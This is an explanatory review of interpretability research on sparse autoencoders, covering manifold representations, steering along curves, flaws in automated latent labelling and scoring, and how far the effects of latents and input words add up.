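Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE can capture a manifold if it reconstructs the manifold accurately, some group of its latents spans exactly the right subspace, and no two directions in its dictionary are too similar. For a loop in a plane, the dot product of any two directions must be below 1/3. However, the proof assumes an idealised method of choosing the latents' strengths. In a trained SAE these strengths can't be negative, so two latents can cover less than half of a loop centred on zero unless the SAE's constant term happens to shift the loop.

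### Tests with known shapes and real models

To see what SAEs do in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first made artificial activations from shapes they had chosen. They placed 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four of these shapes. They then trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many latents could be active at once, from 3 to 25.

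SAEs captured shapes best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and with more, many redundant latents described the same shape. The amount of sparsity can therefore determine whether an SAE describes a shape as one object or as fragments. The results can't show whether language models are built from sums of such shapes, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

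For a more realistic test, they trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts including colours, ages, temperatures and dates. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful first, and measured how well the group reconstructed the concept's manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents the manifold's dimensions required. This dilution means that today's SAEs preserve the shapes but spread each one across many latents.

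Some of the pieces are meaningful. On the curve for years, some latents were active only on years with the same last digit, and others tracked the decade. "Years ending in 7" is a reasonable property for a model to represent, even though it leaves out the order of the years.

### Putting the pieces back together

If a shape is spread across many latents, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. They can't rely on the latents having similar directions, because latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and latents for opposite sides of a loop may point in opposite directions.

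Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together. They recorded each latent as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The h terms account for how often each latent is active, and each J measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together or apart once the model has accounted for the others. The model has the same form as the pairwise models of binding sites. A strongly positive J suggests that two latents jointly capture a manifold, while a strongly negative J suggests that they cover different parts of one. For example, a latent for Tuesday is rarely active together with a latent for Friday. The method therefore groups latents by the absolute value of J.

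In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the J values clearly separated the three concepts. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well. Similarity of direction did not separate the concepts, although it had been enough for Engels and colleagues to find the weekday circle in GPT-2. Nine latents are too few to settle which measure works best.

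The full procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a manifold the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. But the SAE's 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs, and concepts that often appear in the same texts can look like parts of one shape. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround until researchers have tools that look for shapes directly.

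### Does accurate reconstruction answer the critics?

Bhalla and colleagues use manifolds to answer critics of SAEs. They say that latents change between training runs because there are many ways to divide up a curve, and that manifolds also explain why steering with single latents often fails and why many latents are hard to interpret. They argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, so the mistake is to interpret the latents one at a time.

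Their comparison of different SAEs supports this. The directions of individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but the latents' responses to points on a particular manifold matched much more closely. The SAEs had apparently learned the same shape but divided it among their latents differently.

This reply has limits, though, because accurate reconstruction overall doesn't guarantee that every shape survives. The researchers analysed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, but an SAE could lose a manifold responsible for 1% of the variance entirely and still exceed that threshold. Preserving geometry also isn't enough to make a description good, since the raw activations preserve it perfectly and nobody can read them. The critics are right that single latents often make poor descriptions, but grouping the latents may recover something that discarding the SAE would lose.

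### When steering along one direction fails

Steering is a practical test of the single-direction format. If a concept is a direction, adding more of that direction should produce more of the concept. The days of the week, however, lie on a circle of radius 1. The point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, so it carries very little information about the day.

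In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along straight lines and along curves. They fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. For weekdays, the model's predictions passed through the days in order along the curve. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

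The researchers also measured how far the predictions strayed from those the model normally makes. Lower numbers are better:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The researchers then searched for activations that would produce a normal sequence of predictions. For all four tasks, the paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, although the match for ages was only moderate (R² = 0.47). This is stronger evidence than the table because the search targeted only the model's outputs.

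Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curve is better only at the points in between. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" could set the activations directly to the endpoint. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curves when the goal is to make a model's predictions match a particular probability distribution, where intermediate values matter more.

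For behaviours such as honesty, nobody knows what curve to follow. Researchers usually collect pairs of examples with and without the behaviour, and steer with the average difference between their activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this method on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering worked best when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average direction. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, some differences were almost perpendicular to the average.

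Braun concludes that a straight line is often a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. But the results are correlations, and noise or a mixture of several behaviours in one dataset could also make the differences vary in direction. Braun also found directions that fully separated the two kinds of example, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence of a linear representation, because with only 1,000 examples and 4,096-dimensional activations, some direction would almost certainly separate the examples even if the labels were random.

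*Curveball Steering* (2026) found that activations in different regions need different steering directions, often far from the single direction that fits the whole dataset. We would expect this if concepts were curved, because the direction along a curve changes from point to point. But *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains the variation between samples without curved concepts, by keeping each concept as a direction and dropping the assumption that different concepts are perpendicular.

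The "cat" and "happy" example shows that overlap alone can give steering a side effect. The probe for "cat" was (1, −1), which equals two units of the "cat" direction minus one unit of the "happy" direction. Steering with this probe would add to "cat" but also make the text less happy. Whether that mattered would depend on the text. Curvature and overlap would both make the effect of steering vary between samples, so researchers can't tell from variation alone which one is responsible.

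A direction can also change its meaning within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions that correlate with properties such as factuality. Statements that the model represented as factual at the start could later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. The change mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts stayed where they were. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects early and late in a conversation. The direction may represent what is true within the current conversation. If so, a single direction would still be an adequate format, but the label "factual" would be wrong.

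## What do highlighted tokens and short labels leave out?

A direction can be accurate even when its label is wrong, as the label "factual" may have been. A token highlight shows where a latent was active but not which earlier words were responsible, as with the function name "bar". A label can state that the latent depends on earlier words, but the language model that writes the label usually gets little evidence of this, and labels that leave it out rarely score worse on the usual tests.

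### From a latent to a scored label

Most researchers label latents with a procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. They run the model over a large body of text and keep the excerpts in which a latent is most active. A program cuts a short window around the token with the highest activation in each excerpt and marks the active tokens. A language model called the explainer writes a label based on the marked excerpts. A second language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the latent is active in other excerpts.

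The length of the excerpts varies. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) keeps up to 18 tokens on either side of the strongest one and marks every stretch with at least 60% of the maximum activation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that the examples Neuronpedia stores for one GPT-2 SAE are only 17 tokens long, and that about nine in ten have the strongest token exactly in the middle.

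Each step relies on an assumption:

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Choose a body of text | it contains everything that activates the latent |
| Keep the strongest excerpts | weaker activations have the same meaning |
| Cut a window | everything relevant is nearby |
| Mark the active tokens | the active token shows why the latent is active |
| Write one label | one phrase covers all the excerpts |
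| Score the label | a wrong label would fail on the test excerpts |

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of score. In detection, the scorer decides which excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the right tokens are marked in the excerpts. In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations are all on the concept in the label.

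### A latent for river banks

Suppose that a latent is active on "bank", but only if the text has already mentioned a river. One of its strongest excerpts might be this invented sentence, with the active token in bold:

We followed the river for an hour and then ate lunch on the **bank**.

The highlight marks only "bank" because the latent is inactive on "river". The display would look the same if the latent were active on every occurrence of "bank", or if its activation depended on the mention of lunch.

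The window can also leave out the clue. If each word is one token, "river" comes ten tokens before "bank". A 17-token window centred on "bank" starts eight tokens before it, at "an hour", so the explainer would not be given the word "river".

Suppose the explainer then writes the label "the word bank", and the scorer tests it on 50 excerpts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. Few random excerpts contain "bank", so nearly all the scorer's predictions are correct. If the 50 inactive excerpts were all about financial banks, the scorer would use the same label to predict activity in all 100 and be right on only 50. With the label "bank, after a mention of a river", it would be right every time in both tests, so the score on random excerpts barely distinguishes the two labels.

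Highlighting cannot express the condition in any excerpt, but a slightly longer label could. A researcher who suspected the condition could test it by replacing "river" with "motorway" and checking whether the latent was still active.

### Tracing an activation to earlier tokens

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced CircuitLens, a method that looks for the missing words directly. For a transcoder latent, it estimates how much each earlier token contributed to an activation through each attention head. It keeps the active tokens and those with unusually large contributions, and hides the rest of the excerpt. In the river example, the explainer would ideally see only "river … bank".

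Keeping only the tokens that contribute most to a latent's activation can reveal patterns that highlights miss. One latent in layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B was active on names and things that seemed to have little in common. When the researchers did this, they found that the text had either mentioned each thing before or introduced it with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The latent apparently responds to things the reader can already identify.

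CircuitLens also groups excerpts by which earlier latents and attention heads contributed. Latents in the first layer averaged 1.05 groups each, and those in layer 7 averaged 4.5. The explainer describes each group separately and then merges the descriptions, whereas an ordinary label has to cover all the excerpts at once. The number of groups depends on the clustering settings, so some groups may be variants of one pattern.

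Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to judge CircuitLens's descriptions against ordinary labels. When CircuitLens used the same 2.3 billion tokens of text as a standard method, and also drew on the strongest excerpts, its descriptions scored highest across the layers tested, especially on measures of what activates a latent. With 24 million tokens, about 1% as many, CircuitLens was still competitive with the standard method and sometimes did better. It also produced far fewer descriptions with very low clarity, which measures whether a language model can use a description to write text that activates the latent.

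The comparison on the same text used the same latents and available excerpts, which suggests that the highlight format is part of the problem. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) provides separate evidence from a model that processes images and text. In early results, giving the explainer attention heat maps in addition to the strongest examples typically raised the labels' F1 score by about 0.2.

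### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Other failures come from the choice of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They gave it sentences from four datasets. BERT produces one list of numbers for a whole sentence, and for each neuron in that list, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

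In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events, such as a newsletter announcing the rock band Queen's new contract. In novels, they described characters taking things like a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and a plausible label.

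Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in most of the top sets:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 |

On average, a neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a direction's top sentences is weak evidence that the network uses that direction to represent anything.

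Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so those furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. The main fault was the choice of examples, because more varied text would have exposed the mistaken labels, though it wouldn't have given the random directions a single meaning.

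*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons are less vulnerable to this illusion. It studies neurons that each promote one particular next token and draws examples from the Pile, a varied collection of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

SAE latents should also be less vulnerable, because most are inactive on most text, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence. But in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a latent in an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that had a label about climate change and was active on almost 97% of tokens. Even if the label fits the latent's strongest excerpts, it describes little of the latent's other activity.

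The choice of excerpts affects scores as well as labels. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring with different random draws of activating examples from the same text. The draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. For three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The labels stayed similar in wording and the average scores were fairly stable, so a researcher who checked only those would not have noticed that the ranking was unreliable.

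The effect of varying the text is harder to interpret, because a latent for program code should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But the rankings also changed between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

### Coffee, poison and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested latents with labels about coffee by giving the model short phrases with and without context:

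| Label | What the latent responded to |
|---|---|
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" on its own |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to coffee" | the token "coff", including in "coffin" |

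The first latent resembles the river example. A highlight would mark "coffee" or "wine" but not "cup of", which may be why the explainer described drinks. The second also depends on context, but its label gives a reader some idea of what to expect. None of the labels shows how much the surrounding words matter.

The third latent is labeled as a coffee feature, but it represents something simpler, a piece of a word that "coffee" and "coffin" share. When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The label is wrong probably because the explainer's excerpts were mostly about coffee, a much more common word than "coffin". Ronge and colleagues argue that such latents undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. That is a fair objection to treating the latent as a coffee detector, but it doesn't show that the format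 failed, because a direction can represent a piece of a word.

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar latents. The researchers took five coffee-related latents from one layer and chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. The matching latent was the most active for only two of the five sets. The study can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers picked the examples by hand and tested only a few words of context.

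Overly broad labels occur elsewhere too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the latent at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another latent was labelled as third-person singular verbs but was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, a more specific phrase fitted better, so the short-label format was adequate.

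Poor labels can also distort later research. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used automatic labels as the correct answers when testing models that explain latents. People then reviewed 100 explanations that a language model had marked as completely wrong. They attributed 43.5% of the errors to poor labels and 27% to mistakes by the models being tested.

### Testing a latent without a label

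If a text written from a label doesn't activate a latent, the problem could be the label or the latent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) removed the label from the test. For each latent, they collected 15 excerpts, each containing an active token and the ten tokens on either side of it. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote ten similar texts based on these excerpts. A latent's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it.

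The study sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 met its conditions. Of these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9. Most of those responded to the new texts, but 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Of the 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, meaning that at least eight of the ten new texts failed to activate the latent.

The generated texts could have been poor imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare them with real excerpts. The judges couldn't distinguish 79% of the failed texts from the latent's own excerpts, compared with 83% of other texts that had activated the latent. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

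Tian and colleagues conclude that the latents themselves are unreliable. Absorption is one possible cause. If a latent for mathematics fails to activate on algebra, the label "mathematics" would describe every excerpt correctly but would not show that algebra is missing. A longer label could list the exceptions, but the researcher would first have to find them.

Some of these latents may instead follow a consistent rule that people can't see in a short excerpt. The study can't rule this out, because it relies on human judgement to decide whether the texts match. It also excluded latents with too few examples and latents that were inactive on more than a tenth of their own shortened excerpts. The second criterion would exclude many latents that depend on distant words, like the one for river banks, so the results mainly concern latents that nearby text is enough to activate.

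In other cases, the excerpts have nothing in common. *DECODE* (2026) attributes this to the SAE, because there is no pattern for a label to summarise.

### Near misses

The river example suggested that random negative examples make a scoring test too easy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) also used harder negative examples, in which the latent was inactive but another latent with a similar direction was active. One language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and another used the labels to predict the latents' activity. The two models then swapped roles.

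The average AUROC for standard SAEs, across eight language models and both arrangements, was 0.77 with random negatives and 0.68 with the harder ones. Guessing gives 0.5, so the harder negatives removed about a third of the labels' advantage over guessing. The labels still contained useful information, but much of it was about the general topic.

This test doesn't determine whether the labels or the latents were at fault. A label may be too broad, like "the word bank". Or it may describe a sensible category that the latent covers only partly because of absorption. Checking which latent is active on each near miss, and whether it and the original latent together cover the category, would help distinguish these explanations.

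Most scores also ignore how strongly a latent is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructed 80 artificial latents, each with two labels. Both labels named the right trigger, but one correctly described which cases produced high and medium activations and the other swapped them. Scorers based on yes-or-no questions, including fuzzing, rated the correct label higher for at most 22 of the 80 latents. A scorer that predicted activation strength in a few levels rated it higher for 67. Labels can describe these differences, but yes-or-no scoring gives no reason to include them.

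Chen found a more basic problem with fuzzing, which is that the number of marked tokens often reveals whether an excerpt is active. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for a GPT-2 SAE, inactive excerpts had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had produced the stored scores. The rule relied on information about how many marks the inactive excerpts had, but a version without this information still reached 0.905.

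The language models didn't appear to use the count, and Chen didn't show that published rankings of latents were wrong. In a test on excerpts without these clues, simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when the scorer was given the correct label, and 0.013 when it was given another latent's label. So labels do help predict activations. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a flaw in the test's design lets a rule that ignores the label score higher on the same excerpts.

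### High scores on random networks

An accurate label can also describe something that the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled the latents in the usual way. For many of the models, the label scores were similar to those for the trained versions, though the gap was larger for the smallest models.

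A network with random weights still always converts a given token into the same list of numbers. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "bank", and the label "the word bank" will predict that latent's activity well. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random list, the label scores fell nearly to chance.

To compare how complex the latents were, the researchers measured the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. The entropy is zero if all the activation is on one token, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that their latents depended less on particular tokens. It generally stayed lower in the random models, so the two kinds of model had different latents even when their label scores were similar.

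The labels may be accurate for both trained and untrained models, so a high score isn't evidence that the latent reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show SAEs finding more in trained models, and leave open whether they do.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In some versions, they fixed the latents' directions at random or let them move at most about 37 degrees from a random starting point. In another, they used fixed random weights to help determine when each latent is active. The restricted SAEs reached a label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. As with the random directions in BERT, researchers could write convincing labels for latents that training had barely shaped.

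### When one token is enough

If a latent responds to one token in every context, highlighting that token shows both where the latent activates and why, and a label can name the token. Highlights leave out less when more latents are like this.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues estimated the number with a second method, WeightLens, which uses the model's and transcoder's weights to find tokens that should activate a latent, either directly or through latents in earlier layers. It then runs the model on those tokens and keeps the ones that do. This doesn't require a collection of texts or an explainer. WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The figure can be higher for a single layer, and *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the latents in one layer of a GPT-2 SAE could each be activated by a single token.

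For these latents, descriptions from WeightLens were about as good as ordinary labels, or better, at helping a language model write text that activated the latent. But ordinary labels scored higher on purity, which suggests that some latents also respond to things that a list of tokens leaves out. For example, a latent that activates on "bank" alone may be inactive on "bank" after "investment".

In Gemma and Llama, such latents were most common in early layers and much rarer in the middle ones, where more latents depended on context. When WeightLens couldn't find a reliable token for a latent, its ordinary label also tended to be poor, so highlights worked worst for these latents.

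*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent can affect where the next layer's attention heads attend without corresponding to any recognisable token in the input or output. Highlighting more tokens or choosing better excerpts wouldn't reveal that effect.

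## What is missed when features are described one at a time and one token at a time?

Even an accurate label for every latent would leave out how the latents work together. Describing them one at a time assumes that each has a separate effect, as a position weight matrix (PWM) assumes of each position in a binding site. SAE training also assumes that tokens are independent. The assumption of separate effects is fairly accurate for latents in the later layers of a network, but much less accurate for words and for steering. The assumption that tokens are independent mostly affects what an SAE learns, not what it could express.

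### A latent for "sta" that skips "state"

Two latents can each have an accurate label and still divide a concept badly. *DECODE* describes such a pair in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". An interpretability expert who read excerpts for both latents side by side noticed that the first seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state".

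The labels accurately described each latent's excerpts. A highlight display doesn't mark the missing word, because it contains only excerpts in which the latent is active. The usual scores wouldn't reveal the gap either, because few random excerpts contain "state".

An SAE sometimes spreads one concept over several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits are useful, such as when one latent covers algebra and another covers geometry. Absorption is less useful because it leaves a general latent with arbitrary exceptions. For example, the latent for words starting with S stays inactive on "short".

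The sparsity penalty favours giving a common combination of features its own latent. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) is the direction for everything else about the word "short", so the activation on "short" is (1, 1). A single latent pointing at (1, 1) has a penalty of 1.41λ, compared with 2λ for two separate latents. The general "starts with S" latent then has to stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the S direction twice.

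The information is still present but split across latents. In this example, adding 0.71 times the strength of the "short" latent to the strength of the S latent gives the correct reading for "starts with S" on every word. But researchers can do this only if they know which latents to combine, and the label of a latent for "short" is unlikely to mention that the word starts with S.

The *DECODE* study found few bad splits, but it may have undercounted them. Three experts each judged between 59 and 79 pairs by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of the SAE's 16,384 latents. This gave totals of 57, 18 and 42 latents with bad splits, each less than 0.4% of the SAE. One author later labelled 233 latents more carefully, with help from a language model. By that standard, the experts' sessions had caught only 23% to 44% of the bad splits.

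By default, the system also skips pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity below 0.40. The two latents in the example above have a similarity of 0.71, so they would pass this filter. If the rest of the activation on "short" were three times as large, the combined latent would point along (1, 3) and the similarity would be 0.32. The system would then classify the pair as soundly separated without showing it to anyone.

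### Do the effects of latents add up?

Even when latents divide a concept sensibly, the effect of one can depend on another. An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding up latents, but the layers that follow are nonlinear. Removing two latents together may therefore change the model's output by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much this matters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and recorded the output after removing each of 384 random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They fitted an additive model, with one effect for each latent, to 256 of the results and tested it on the other 128. They measured interaction as the share of the variance that the additive model leaves unexplained.

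The film-review example from the first section shows how to read this measure. The sentiment scores were 0 with neither word, 2 with "good", −0.5 with "not" and −1.5 with "not good". The best additive model predicts 0.75, 1.25, −1.25 and −0.75 for these four cases, which leaves 35% of the variance unexplained. It gives "good" an effect of +0.5, but the actual effect is +2 without "not" and −1 with it. An additive model can therefore explain most of the variance and still get a word's effect wrong in every context.

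Ma and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six simple tasks, such as copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. At a fairly late layer in each model, the additive model left only 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained on a typical prompt. At early layers, it left 11% to 32%. The results for Llama on a task that compares numbers show this trend and an exception to it:

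| Layer | Unexplained by separate effects | Unexplained after adding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 10% |
| 16 | 13% | 3.1% |
| 21 | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 21% | 4.6% |

A change at an early layer passes through more of the network, so interactions have more chances to develop. To separate this from the effect of the latents, the researchers randomly mixed the same 16 contributions into new directions with the same total. The mixed directions also became more additive with depth in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the trend doesn't depend on the SAE.

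However, the effects of SAE latents were closer to additive than those of the mixed directions in all 18 combinations of model and task. For verb agreement in Mistral, the unexplained share was 2.2% for latents and 12% for mixed directions, but the difference was tiny in two other cases. This is better evidence that SAE training finds useful units than the label scores in the previous section, which were similar for trained and random networks.

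Adding a term for every pair of latents increased the model from 17 numbers to 137. The pairwise model ranked subsets by their effect more accurately in all 18 cases, but there was little room for improvement because the average rank correlation was already 0.978. It rose to 0.996.

Additivity in this sense is weaker than what a PWM assumes, because the researchers fitted a separate model to each prompt. A PWM gives a base the same score in every binding site, but here a latent could make the right answer more likely in one prompt and less likely in another, and the effects within each prompt could still add up perfectly. The test also can't detect interactions with latents the researchers never removed, since those stayed fixed.

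Additivity also depends on the size of the intervention. Removing only half of each contribution, rather than all of it, made the effects more additive in eight of nine cases. We would expect this of any smooth function, because its curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance.

Steering produced much larger interactions. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions, each for a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. Testing each direction only on its own would have given a poor idea of which combinations worked best.

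The scale of measurement may explain some of the difference. Accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the highest score. The other tests used logits, which change smoothly and are the scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities.

### Latents that share a neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for interactions at individual neurons. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations at several layers. In an MLP layer, each neuron adds up the inputs from all the active latents and outputs zero if the total is negative. The researchers call the latent with the largest input to a neuron dominant. They define the interaction between the dominant latent i and another latent j at that neuron as

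I(i, j) = c × |uⱼwⱼ|

where uⱼ is the strength of latent j, wⱼ is the weight connecting it to the neuron, and c depends on how strongly the neuron affects the next layer. The formula comes from the error of a description that keeps only the dominant latent at each neuron.

This measure can differ from the interaction formula used so far. Suppose the dominant latent contributes 3 to a neuron and another latent contributes 2. The neuron outputs 5, the sum of its outputs for each latent alone, so the earlier formula gives no interaction. If the second latent contributes −2 instead, the neuron outputs 1, while its separate outputs are 3 and 0, so the interaction is −2. The crosscoder measure is the same in both cases. It shows where latents share a neuron, which is necessary but not sufficient for them to interact there. However, the researchers got similar results when they repeated their main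 test with the Shapley–Taylor index, a standard interaction score that takes far longer to compute.

The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's total input, ignoring signs. When they kept only the dominant latent at each neuron in the middle layer, the reconstruction retained 10% of its performance.

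Interactions don't necessarily account for the other 90%, because an additive description could use all the latents. Keeping one latent per neuron is more like predicting how well a protein binds from only the most important base in each site, which would work poorly even if every base contributed independently.

The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the inputs from all but the dominant latent. They could raise the dominant latent's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, the dominant latents alone retained 63% of performance. A stronger penalty halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

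The network was the same throughout, so the amount of sharing depends partly on the dictionary. Ordinary training doesn't encourage latents to stay separate, and label scores are similar whether or not they do. In a test of whether labels matched the latents' activity, labels for the penalised crosscoder correctly identified 88% of active examples and 92% of inactive ones, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary one. Much of the sharing therefore seems to result from a poor dictionary fit that better training can improve. However, the results cover only MLP layers in small models, and latents can also affect each other through attention.

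### Words that only make sense together

Interactions between the words a model reads are much larger. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". But if we hide "never", the model classifies the sentence as negative, so the positive effect of "fails" depends on "never".

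*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) points out that pairs can be especially hard to find when the separate scores cancel. If one word scores +2 and another −2, their sum is zero, so the pair looks unimportant however strongly the words affect each other. The paper therefore scores pairs directly, in both directions.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues' program, SPEX, relies on only a few of these groups having much effect. It hides different sets of words, records the model's output each time, and writes the output as a sum:

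f(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(m·k)

Here m records which words are visible, and k stands for a group of words. The term for a group changes sign whenever we hide or reveal one of its words. For a pair of words, 4F equals their interaction averaged over the ways of hiding the other words. In the "not good" example, F is −0.75, so the interaction is −3.

SPEX chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover a message from a noisy signal. Here it recovers the few large terms, so the program doesn't have to check every group. One question-answering example had 128 sentences, which make 341,376 possible groups of three. The strongest of these consisted of exactly the sentences that people had marked as necessary.

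To find out how much interactions matter, Kang and colleagues also fitted models that included every group up to a given size. The table shows how much of the variance in the output these models explained when the researchers hid random parts of the text. Blanks mean that there were too many groups to compute:

| Text | Separate effects | With pairs | With threes | With fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
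| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | | |
| Wikipedia questions, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| Wikipedia questions, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 59% | | |
| Counting and arithmetic, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | | |

A small model fine-tuned for sentiment scored the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Each word in a review can contribute some sentiment by itself, but the Wikipedia questions require facts from more than one article, so one sentence may be useless without another. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, separate effects explained 59% of the variance and SPEX explained 71%.

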